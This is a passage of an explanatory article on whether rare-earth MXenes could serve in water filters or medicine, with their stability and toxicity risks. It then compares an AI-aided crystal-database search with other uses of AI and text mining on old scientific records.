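Coatings can slow the damage. *Exploring the potential of MXenes in advanced energy, environmental, and biomedical applications* describes a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues coated a MXene with oily molecules and fixed it to polyester fabric. The fabric uses sunlight to evaporate seawater, leaving the salt behind. In salt water, it evaporated 1.26 kilograms per square metre per hour at first and about 1.22 after 40 days. That is encouraging for titanium carbide, but a water company expects a membrane to last for years.

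### Could the new compounds filter water?

A membrane of carbide halides would need separated sheets, which the Linköping team has not made. The chlorides and bromides are the most likely to separate, but researchers would have to do this without water or oxygen. A manufacturer could then seal the material against air in a battery or transistor, but in a water filter it would have to touch water.

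The thulium compound's colour change and swelling in air suggest what would happen next. In the lanthanide compounds, carbon carries a strong negative charge, as it does in aluminium carbide, which reacts with water to give methane. A plausible reaction for gadolinium carbide bromide is therefore:

Gd2CBr2 + 4 H2O → 2 Gd(OH)2Br + CH4

The speed of this reaction is unknown. Some compounds may react slowly, since the inside of Y2CF2 crystals survived for weeks in air, but thin sheets would have little protection.

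A rough calculation suggests that such a membrane would wear out before it badly contaminated the water. The calculation assumes that the membrane starts with one gram of material per square metre, loses 1 per cent of that a day, and lets water through as fast as Zhang and Qiu's did at 3 bar. Each square metre would then filter about 8,000 litres a day, and that water would pick up 10 milligrams of material, or a little over 1 microgram per litre. The membrane would be gone in about 100 days. Water left standing against it overnight would contain far more material per litre.

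The carbide halides would also be a strange choice for adsorption. In titanium carbide, oxygen and hydroxyl groups on the surface attract metal ions, but these compounds have halogens there instead. Water might replace the halogens with hydroxyl, but the product could soon be an ordinary rare-earth hydroxide. Rare earths are already used in water treatment. Lake managers spread clay containing lanthanum, which binds the phosphate that algae need to grow, but this doesn't require an MXene.

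Results for titanium carbide cannot show whether rare-earth MXenes would work in these applications. In *MBenes for Advanced Water Treatment and Desalination Membranes*, Almulla and Dweiri (2026) discuss metal borides, another family of layered materials that has had few membrane tests. They use MXene results to suggest how boride membranes might work, but not as evidence that those membranes do work. The same caution makes sense for rare-earth MXenes, because their metals and surfaces both differ from those of titanium carbide.

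The oxysulfides are more robust. Television manufacturers applied Y2O2S phosphor to screens as a slurry in water, so the compound can at least survive a wet production process. Acid is a different matter, because it dissolves oxysulfides and releases hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas:

Gd2O2S + 6 H⁺ → 2 Gd³⁺ + H2S + 2 H2O

Strong bonds cross the supposed gap between sheets in these crystals, so water would have to flow between grains instead. In a bed of tightly packed spheres, the narrowest openings are about 15 per cent of a sphere's diameter. Phosphor grains 5 micrometres across would leave openings of roughly 0.8 micrometres, which could stop silt and some bacteria but not dye or salt. To get openings of 1 nanometre, a manufacturer would need grains of about 7 nanometres and a way to keep them from washing out. Ceramic filters of aluminium oxide already do the coarser filtering more cheaply.

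Oxysulfide powder could also go into a plastic membrane, as the titanium carbide flakes did in the polysulfone sheet. A fair test would compare it with the same amount of titanium dioxide or silica, which cost much less.

### What established MXenes do in medicine

Most medical research on MXenes uses titanium carbide, and much of it relies on the material's high conductivity. *MXene Chemistries for Biomedicine* (Alkaya, Cagliani and colleagues, 2026) describes flexible electrodes that record muscle, heart and brain signals through the skin without the usual conductive gel. Other electrodes are implanted next to nerve tissue. Transparent ones let researchers photograph cells while recording their electrical activity.

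In one study they describe, Cui Ye and colleagues tested a skin patch carrying gold nanoparticles and MXene on people. The patch measures oestradiol, a sex hormone, in sweat and sends the results by radio. It detected less than one picomole of oestradiol (under 0.3 billionths of a gram) per litre. Because the MXene stays on the skin instead of circulating in the blood, this kind of device has a shorter route to ordinary use than an injected drug.

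The new compounds would be poor replacements in such devices. A printed wire 5 centimetres long, 1 millimetre wide and 10 micrometres thick, leading from an electrode to an amplifier, would have a resistance of about 2 ohms if it were made of the most conductive titanium carbide. With the lowest resistivity that the Chinese Academy of Sciences reports for lanthanide MXenes, the same wire would have a resistance of about 16,000 ohms, comparable to that of the skin contact. A metal wire underneath would solve that problem, but sweat would still reach the MXene.

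Researchers also use MXenes to heat tumours. They inject the flakes and shine near-infrared light on the tumour, since this light passes through tissue better than visible light. Titanium carbide absorbs the light and turns it into heat. To absorb the common laser wavelength of 808 nanometres well, a semiconductor needs a band gap below 1.53 electronvolts. Y2CF2 and Tm2CF2, with gaps of about 2.1 electronvolts, would mostly let the light pass. Some of the Ningbo chlorides and bromides have small enough gaps, though titanium carbide already absorbs across the whole near-infrared range.

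Antibacterial coatings are another use. Khan and colleagues attribute MXenes' antibacterial effect to sharp edges, reactive defects and oxidation, all of which damage bacterial membranes. A rare-earth MXene might also kill bacteria, but perhaps only because it was dissolving. Researchers could check by soaking the powder in water, filtering it out and testing the water alone on bacteria.

### How safe are the established ones?

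Many studies have found that titanium carbide does little harm to cells at low and moderate doses. Alkaya and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the dose and the particular product. Fluorine-rich surfaces, etching residues and poor washing all increase the damage to cells. Flakes covered mainly with oxygen and hydroxyl do less harm. The flakes can also cause inflammation as they oxidize into titanium dioxide.

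This is a bad sign for the new fluorides, whose surfaces are entirely fluorine, but the comparison is loose. Combustion leaves no etching acid behind, and fluorine bound firmly in a crystal may do less harm than fluorine that escapes. However, a cell test would also measure the effects of by-products, such as the thulium fluoride and thulium carbide in the Tm2CF2 powder.

Alkaya and colleagues write that clinical use of MXenes is limited because researchers don't know enough about where MXenes go in the body over months or years, how they break down, or how the body gets rid of them. They also cite a computer survey that found 998 stable or nearly stable MXenes among 2,784 candidates, including promising lanthanide and actinide compounds. Surveys of this kind judge stability relative to competing solids, so they don't show whether a compound would be stable in blood.

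### What could rare earths add?

Gadolinium is the most obvious candidate, since hospitals already use it as a contrast agent in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner detects signals from hydrogen, mostly in water. Gadolinium's seven unpaired electrons make nearby hydrogen nuclei return to their resting state faster, so tissue containing the metal looks brighter in the usual kind of image.

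Water has to come very close to gadolinium for the metal to brighten an MRI image. In a stack of 100 Gd2CCl2 sheets, only 2 of the 200 gadolinium layers are next to the outside, and chlorine covers even those. A contrast agent made of these stacks would therefore waste most of its gadolinium. Separate sheets would expose more of it, but they would also react faster. Magnetic particles can affect water farther away, but they darken the image instead of brightening it.

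Gd2O2S also glows under X-rays, which provides a second signal. In 2013 Chen, Moore and colleagues used this glow to track the release of the cancer drug doxorubicin from hollow Gd2O2S particles containing europium. The drug absorbs some of the particles' light, so the colour of the glow changes as the drug leaves. In laboratory tests, release had a time constant of about 36 days at pH 7.4, the acidity of blood, and 21 hours at pH 5, closer to the acidity of the compartments where cells digest particles. The particles also darkened MRI images, and particles without the drug did not reduce cell survival at concentrations up to 250 micrograms per millilitre.

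This is much better evidence of a medical use than anything available for the new carbides, but it is still early. When the team injected empty particles into a mouse, the particles collected in its liver and spleen, and a cell test cannot show the effects of years of storage there. The result also depended on using Gd2O2S as a phosphor. The particles did not need separate sheets or high conductivity, so calling the material a MXene suggests no obvious improvement.

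Gadolinium particles for radiotherapy handle the storage problem in another way. AGuIX, a French product in clinical trials, is meant to increase the effect of radiation on tumours. Its particles are about 5 nanometres across, small enough for the kidneys to remove, and each gadolinium ion sits in a molecular cage. A typical MXene flake is hundreds of times wider and has no such cage.

### Free gadolinium, uranium and thorium

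A free gadolinium ion is almost the same size as a calcium ion and can block calcium channels in nerve and muscle cells. Ordinary MRI agents avoid this by binding each ion tightly to an organic molecule, and the kidneys then excrete the two together. Even so, in 2006 doctors linked some of these agents to nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, a disease that hardens the skin and sometimes the internal organs. The patients had severe kidney disease, so the agent stayed in their bodies longer and had more time to release gadolinium. In 2017, European regulators suspended several of the agents that bind gadolinium less tightly.

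A normal MRI dose contains a large amount of gadolinium, about 1.1 grams for a 70-kilogram adult. If particles delivered the same amount and 1 per cent dissolved, they would release 11 milligrams of free gadolinium. The leak would be hard to recognise from the image, because free gadolinium touches more water than bound gadolinium and brightens the picture more, so leaking particles could be mistaken for an unusually good contrast agent.

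Gd2O2S could harm cells even if it barely dissolves in pure water. In 2014, Li, Ji and colleagues studied rare-earth oxide particles inside cells. The particles dissolved in the cells' acidic digestive compartments, and the metal then combined with phosphate, some of it taken from the cells' own membranes. The damaged compartments set off inflammation. Gd2O2S contains layers of gadolinium and oxygen and dissolves in acid, so it might do the same. Treating the oxide particles with phosphate beforehand made them less harmful, and the same treatment would be worth trying with oxysulfides.

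The four thorium and uranium compounds in the Treasure Chest have no sensible use in drinking water or the body. Uranium is radioactive and chemically toxic to the kidneys, and the World Health Organization's guideline value for it in drinking water is 30 micrograms per litre. U2SN2 is 89 per cent uranium by weight, so dissolving 34 micrograms of it in a litre of water would reach that value.

From about 1930 until the 1950s, doctors injected patients with Thorotrast, a suspension of thorium dioxide particles, to make blood vessels visible in X-ray images. It gave good pictures and caused few immediate symptoms. But the particles barely dissolved, stayed in the liver and spleen, and caused cancers decades later. Gadolinium is not radioactive in the way thorium is, but Thorotrast shows why a particle that survives in the body can be as harmful as one that dissolves.

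### Which tests should come first?

The cheapest tests concern stability, and a compound that fails them needs no animal study. The thresholds below are only reasonable starting points.

| Test | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|
| Keep the powder for 30 days at 37 °C in pure water, salt water, a phosphate solution at pH 7.4 and acid at pH 4.5, and measure dissolved metal, halogen or sulfide, and any gas | More than 1% of the metal dissolves in a liquid that matches the intended use |
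| For a filter, separate the sheets, measure their spacing when wet, and run real waste water across the membrane for at least 30 days | Rejection falls steadily, or metal keeps appearing in the filtered water |
| For a medical use, expose several types of human cell to the powder, to water in which it has soaked, and to the same amount of dissolved metal | Cells die or show inflammation at doses the use would need |
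| Inject animals and track the metal in their organs, urine and faeces for at least six months | Much of the metal stays in the body, or organs show damage |

In the first test, researchers should add a known amount of a stable crystal before taking X-ray patterns, so they can calculate how much of the compound remains. They should also measure the solid that forms in the phosphate solution. Gadolinium phosphate hardly dissolves, so a liquid with almost no gadolinium could mean either that the particles survived or that they turned into gadolinium phosphate.

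## How does this compare with other uses of AI on old scientific records?

The Linköping team looked for one simple pattern in data that already gave the positions of the atoms, so anyone can check its results against a crystal file and an old paper. Most other searches of old records have been harder. Researchers who look for unnoticed links between fields, or for useful properties that nobody has measured, usually get longer lists of candidates and are less certain about each one.

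### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The classic case involved very little computing. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed without doing an experiment that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a search tool for medical researchers, describes his reasoning. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had thicker blood and stiffer red cells than other people. Other papers, whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson went through the titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*.

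This kind of search is now called literature-based discovery. If some papers link A to B, others link B to C, and none links A to C, then a link between A and C may be worth testing.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon ran such a test, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 to 47 minutes. The benefit was limited to primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease. In 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

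Swanson cited an early report of the Albany fish oil trial as support for his approach in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). That seems fair, but the trial was small and did not test his explanation. The Albany team measured blood flow and pressure in the fingers, and said it tried fish oil because the oil helps blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply.

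Programs have struggled to repeat Swanson's success without guidance on where to look. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's alone and ranked everything that shared intermediate links with it. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared links and 1,512th by a more refined statistical measure, so someone working down either list would have had to consider more than a thousand other ideas first. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, came 166th and 458th. The paper notes that Swanson had not worked this way himself, so the ranks are not a criticism of him.

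Many programs record only which terms appear together. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) explain in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* that this approach is popular because it is simple and works on large collections. However, it does not show whether fish oil thickens or thins blood. Their own summary of Swanson's case reverses both links. Reversing both leads to the same conclusion, but reversing only one would have suggested that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse.

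Newer programs use language models to extract full statements, such as "drug X treats disease Y", and to write hypotheses in sentences. Kastrin and colleagues expect this to extend the method beyond medicine, but most systems still read only abstracts, and experts still have to sort the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that most of the possible paths through a large network of concepts are scientifically meaningless. It recommends searching claims backed by evidence instead of words that occur together.

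### Ranking materials by the company their names keep

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for materials whose thermoelectric properties had gone unnoticed. Thermoelectric materials turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Their only input was the text of about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018.

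They used Word2vec, a program that gives every word a list of 200 numbers, called a vector. It adjusts the numbers until each word's vector is good at predicting the words around it, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors a and b is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction.

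The program treats a chemical formula like any other word, so it can compare a compound with the word "thermoelectric" even if the two never appear in the same abstract. CsAgGa2Se4, for example, scored highly because its name tends to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and most have a band gap.

The team ranked 7,663 compounds that no abstract in the collection had mentioned alongside thermoelectric terms, and checked the ranking in three ways:

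- Against calculations. The power factor is one part of what makes a good thermoelectric. The top ten candidates had an average calculated power factor of 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.
- Against measurements. For 83 compounds with experimental data, the ranking had a correlation of 59 per cent with the measured power factors, while density functional theory managed only 31 per cent.
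- Against later papers. The team retrained the program on abstracts from before each of 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018. Researchers were about eight times as likely to study one of its top 50 candidates as a thermoelectric within five years as they were to study a random compound.

The last test is the most interesting because the program had no access to the answers. Its top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included CuGaTe2, which other researchers reported in 2012 and became one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two more, ReS2 and CdIn2Te4, eight or nine years after the cut-off. Nobody had studied the remaining two by the time of the 2019 paper, and both contain expensive or toxic elements.

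The comparison with measurements is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers had already measured those 83 compounds and probably wrote about the good ones more often and more favorably in their abstracts. The program may partly have been repeating what they had written.

The test on later papers has a similar problem, since it measures what scientists chose to study. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) followed it up with 1.5 million papers and about 100,000 candidate compounds. Its model included which scientists had worked on which materials, as well as which words appear together. This improved predictions of discoveries from 2001 onwards by an average of 100 per cent across thermoelectrics, ferroelectrics and photovoltaics. The result suggests that much of what such programs predict is what researchers are already likely to study. Such predictions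 are less useful for finding overlooked materials, but the paper also describes reversing the method to look for promising ideas that few researchers are well placed to have.

Tshitoyan and colleagues did not make or measure any of their candidates, so a high rank is a reason to try a compound. An entry in Linköping's Treasure Chest is instead a claim about the identity of an existing crystal.

### Looking for sheets in known crystals

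The Linköping search most resembles earlier searches of crystal databases for materials that might separate into sheets. In 2018 Mounet, Gibertini and colleagues went through 108,423 known crystals, mostly looking for gaps too wide for ordinary chemical bonds. They found 5,619 that looked layered and calculated that 1,825 might separate into sheets. A search like that could have listed Gd2CCl2 or Y2CCl2 as a layered crystal without connecting it to MXenes.

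Two searches published in 2026 looked for sheets that a method like this would miss. Barnowsky, Timm and Friedrich (2025), in *High-Throughput Prediction of Exfoliable Non-van der Waals Materials from a Universal Potential*, began with crystals in which strong bonds run in all directions. The work, from Dresden, appeared in *Nature Communications* in October 2026. Their method estimates the strength of each bond from the two elements involved and the distance r between the atoms:

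V(r) = D × (1 − e^(α(r₀ − r)))² + C × e^(−γr) ÷ r

The first term describes covalent and metallic bonds, and the second describes the attraction or repulsion between charged atoms. The team fitted the five constants (D, α, r₀, C and γ) separately for each of 1,540 pairs of elements, using calculated data. One program then deletes the weakest bonds until only sheets are left. Another looks for the flat plane that would be cheapest to cut along. For each possible sheet, the team calculated a ratio:

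R = energy needed to break up the sheet ÷ energy needed to free it from the crystal

A high R means that the sheet should come away before it falls apart. The team got 44,030 possible surfaces and sheets from 24,566 crystals. It kept only the 2,531 that had the same composition as the parent crystal and an R above 1.5. More detailed calculations suggested that the atoms would stay in place in 64.4 per cent of these if the sheet were free.

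The team tested the method on crystals that chemists had already split, and it found the right sheet in 23 of 29 cases. However, many of these crystals had an R close to 1. Hematene, a sheet of iron oxide that chemists have made, has an R of only 1.06 and would have missed the cut-off. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on the crystals that made the list. Barnowsky and colleagues expect it to be more reliable there, because small errors matter less when R is high. That is reasonable, but experiments still have to show whether anyone can make the sheets, as SciTechDaily's *A Massive Search of 24,000 Crystals Reveals Thousands of New Possibilities* (2026) notes.

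In *Massive Discovery of Low-Dimensional Materials from Universal Computational Strategy*, Bagheri, Berger and colleagues (2026) searched for materials containing sheets, chains or clusters by using force constants, which describe how strongly one atom responds when another moves. The team, from two Finnish universities and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, narrowed 153,234 entries in the Materials Project to 35,689 and used a machine-learning model to calculate the forces. They treated two atoms as connected if the force constant between them was large enough, then checked how many directions the connected group extended in. A group that extends in two directions is a sheet. They found 9,139 materials with sheets, chains or clusters in them, and earlier methods had treated all of these materials as solid blocks. Of the 3,057 that consist of sheets, 887 looked separable and were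 absent from databases of two-dimensional materials.

The model agreed with density functional theory on 90.2 per cent of 4,458 test materials. That is about as good as one could ask, because two versions of density functional theory agreed with each other on only 90.0 per cent. But roughly one classification in ten could therefore change with the choice of calculation. Some of the starting materials existed only as predictions, so "discovery" in the title means discovery by calculation.

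Both methods measure how strongly the layers hold together, which the Linköping classifier did not. On the scale used by Bagheri and colleagues, a sheet is easy to separate below about 0.56 joules per square metre and potentially separable up to about 2.0. Druffel and colleagues calculated 0.14 for Y2CCl2, which makes it easy to separate, and 0.90 for Y2CF2, which makes it potentially separable. The same kind of calculation could show where an oxysulfide is most likely to split. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *From crystal to new 2D materials space* (2026), the Dresden method is freely available as a web tool, so a first estimate would take little effort.

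### Published answers to "open" problems

In October 2025 two mathematicians, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search for published solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. They started from a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists the problems and marks each as open or solved. After thousands of queries, they had found papers that solved ten of the problems marked open, and partial results on 11 more.

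This was a good result for a literature search. A solution can appear in a paper on another subject, in different notation, without mentioning Erdős, so a search for the problem's name would miss it. A mathematician can also easily check whether the paper proves the statement by reading it.

Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, instead announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had produced the proofs itself. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

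With both Bloom's label and the "theoretical" label in the Materials Project, it was easy to assume that a result didn't exist because its record was missing. The Linköping team guarded against this with its literature search.

A larger study followed in January 2026. Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems marked open, and people checked the promising answers. Of the 13 problems this settled, eight already had solutions in the literature, and the model produced apparently new proofs for the other five. Because AI could by then both find existing solutions and produce ones that seemed new, it became more important to say which it had done. The researchers also warned that a model might reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone noticing, so even an apparently original proof needs a literature search.

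### Known compounds reported as new

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Materials scientists have argued over this claim. The targets came from databases of calculated crystals. Programs trained on recipes from old papers suggested how to make each compound, and those suggestions worked for 35 of the 41. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

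Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's products in a March 2024 paper in *PRX Energy* and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that some of the X-ray analysis was poor and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random.

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide show how this can happen. They have the same crystal structure and mix easily, with the two metals scattered over the same positions. Most calculations have to put each atom in a definite place, so a database may list an orderly arrangement of magnesium and nickel as a separate compound. A chemist who heats the two oxides together may get the familiar mixture. If the software can compare that mixture only with the orderly version, it can report a match to a compound that nobody has made before.

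The way databases record this kind of disorder can make the mistake more likely. They often list it as partly filled positions, and the Materials Project's check for known compounds skipped such entries. The check might therefore never have compared the known version with the predicted one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab work and co-wrote the 2019 thermoelectrics paper, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the laboratory's software. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he defended that result. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A robot that makes most of its target materials is a real achievement even if chemists already knew those materials, but the claim that they were new needed a stronger check.

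This problem is less likely to affect the Linköping team's new compounds. Rare-earth metals, carbon and bromine differ so much in size and charge that they are unlikely to swap places, and electron microscope images show bromine on the faces of the sheets. The fluorides are a little less certain because oxygen and fluorine are hard to tell apart with X-rays, though chemical analysis found little oxygen in fresh Tm2CF2. The team did make a smaller mistake of the same kind when it described at least seven compounds as hypothetical, although chemists had already made them.

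### Where the Linköping search fits

| Search | Input | Method | Check | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil, 1986 | Medical papers | One person comparing titles | Trial with 32 patients | One idea, with some support |
| Thermoelectrics, 2019 | 3.3 million abstracts | Word vectors | Calculations, older measurements and later papers | A ranking of 7,663 compounds |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Published mathematics | Thousands of GPT-5 queries | Mathematicians read the papers | 10 solutions and 11 partial results |
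| Dresden crystals, 2026 | 24,566 crystals | Estimated bond strengths | 29 known cases, then calculations | 2,531 candidate sheets |
| Finnish and Swedish crystals, 2026 | 35,689 crystals | Calculated force constants | Other calculations | 887 candidate sheets |
| Linköping, August 2026 preprint | 541 crystals with the right formula | Random Forest, tags and a literature search | Old papers, with five compounds remade | 38 compounds |

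The Linköping search most resembles the Erdős one. In both, the team knew what it was looking for, the thing already existed, and a person could confirm each find by reading a paper. These conditions also kept both lists short. The Dresden list is more than 60 times as long as Linköping's, but none of the sheets on it has been made yet.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues also followed their search with laboratory work, which none of the other teams in the table did. Remaking five of the 38 compounds is a useful check on the old papers and the new synthesis method, but a weaker test of the search, because nobody seriously doubted that Gd2CF2 existed. The 11 new compounds are better evidence that the search was useful, though the Ningbo team had made compounds with some of the same metals without it.

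An Erdős problem has an exact statement, though, so it is clear whether a proof solves it. Reading old papers could not settle whether Linköping's finds are MXenes, because the term has no agreed definition.

### Can language models read the rest?

A crystal file is about the easiest scientific record for a program to use. Databases already hold between about 100,000 and a million crystal structures, while most other information about materials is in the text, tables and figures of roughly ten million publications (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026, *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning*).

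The papers themselves are much harder to use. One paper may use "LCO" where another uses "LiCoO2". A property may appear in a table, its units in the caption and the measurement temperature in the methods section. A formula in the text may describe what the chemists intended to make rather than what they got. Recipes are even harder to extract, because they have no standard format and a paper may describe the procedure only as "standard". Papers from before about 2000 often exist only as PDFs, and converting them to text can damage formulas. That matters here because 31 of the 38 Treasure Chest compounds were first reported before 2000.

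Language models have made extraction much easier, since they can often handle a new kind of data without special training. *Automated Extraction of Material Properties using LLM-based AI Agents* (2025) describes a set of cooperating models that collected thermoelectric data from about 10,000 papers. On 50 papers that people had checked, the best model, GPT-4.1, had an F1 score of 0.91 for thermoelectric properties and 0.82 for structural details such as the crystal's symmetry. F1 combines two measures:

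F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall is the share of true values that the model finds. If both are 0.91, the model finds 91 of every 100 true values, misses 9 and reports 9 wrong ones. Both kinds of error are twice as common for structural details, which a search like Linköping's would need. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and current ones should do better.

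Errors also add up when a record has many parts. If a recipe has ten details and a model gets each one right 91 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 39 per cent of the recipes it extracts will be completely right. That might be acceptable in a statistical study of thousands of recipes, but a chemist would want to read the original before heating carbon tetrabromide with a reactive metal.

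Even correctly extracted data may not be enough to learn from. Sun and David (2025), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights from text-mined literature recipes*, reviewed a large collection of recipes that earlier language tools had built. Of 53,538 paragraphs about making solids, only 15,144, or 28 per cent, had produced a balanced chemical reaction. The recipes also reflected what chemists were used to doing, so models trained on them mostly learned those habits. The unusual recipes were more valuable because they gave the researchers a new idea about how such reactions proceed, which experiments then supported.

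In a project like Linköping's, a language model would probably be most useful for searching the literature. After the classifier had finished, 237 compounds had no experimental tag, and for each one somebody had to find out whether a chemist had ever made it. GPT-5 did a similar job for the Erdős problems. A model can try old names, reordered formulas and papers in German or French, and a person can rule out a false lead in the few minutes it takes to open the paper. A missed paper is harder to notice, so researchers should not label a compound "never made" just because the model found nothing.

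### What carries over to other materials

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues write that their approach "can be generalized to other materials families". That is very likely true for some families, and there is a precedent in electrides, materials in which some electrons sit in the spaces between atoms instead of belonging to any one atom. Researchers showed in 2013 that Ca2N was a layered electride. In 2014, without machine learning, Inoshita, Jeong and colleagues searched a crystal database for compounds with similar structures and used calculations to pick out the promising ones, including Y2C, the fluoride-ion battery material.

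Researchers defined both MXenes and layered electrides as families long after chemists had made some of their members. A search of old records should work best for families like these, because the older papers could not have used the new name. Looking for new perovskites or spinels would yield less, since crystallographers have sorted compounds into those families for generations. Layered metal borides and MXenes with thicker sheets would be better targets.

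The search also works only for properties that can be read from the record. Researchers can read the order of layers from a crystal file, but not how long a battery will last or how tough an alloy is, since toughness depends on how the alloy was heated and cooled. Glasses and many polymers have no repeating unit for a crystal file to describe. In these cases, researchers would have to use text, with its higher error rates, or calculations that only predict the property.

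Somebody also has to know which pattern to look for. Several MXenes were already in print in 1990, but nobody could have searched for them because nobody had a reason to care about that arrangement of atoms. Programs can look for something more general, such as any sheet, but then they return thousands of candidates, and people have to work out which ones matter. Similarly, Swanson's connection was easy to check once he had thought of blood thickness, but it would have been very hard to pick out of a list of every possible connection.

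Programs cannot reach some records. Harry Eick's 1958 paper on the oxysulfides did not give the atomic positions, so the search found those compounds only because other researchers had worked out the structure and databases had filled in the rest. A compound recorded only in a paper without atomic positions, an unscanned thesis or a company notebook will not appear in the Materials Project. Wrong entries are less of a problem when the final list is short enough to check by hand, as it was in Linköping, but checking the thousands of candidates in the Dresden search that way would not be practical.

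Failed experiments are the largest gap in old records, because chemists seldom publish them. A search can show that somebody made Gd2CF2, but if there is no record of Dy2CF2, nobody can tell whether chemists tried and failed or never tried. In 2016, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues typed up old laboratory notebooks at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, including the reactions that had not worked, and trained a model on them. In tests with new ingredients, the conditions it suggested produced the desired kind of crystal 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by experienced chemists.
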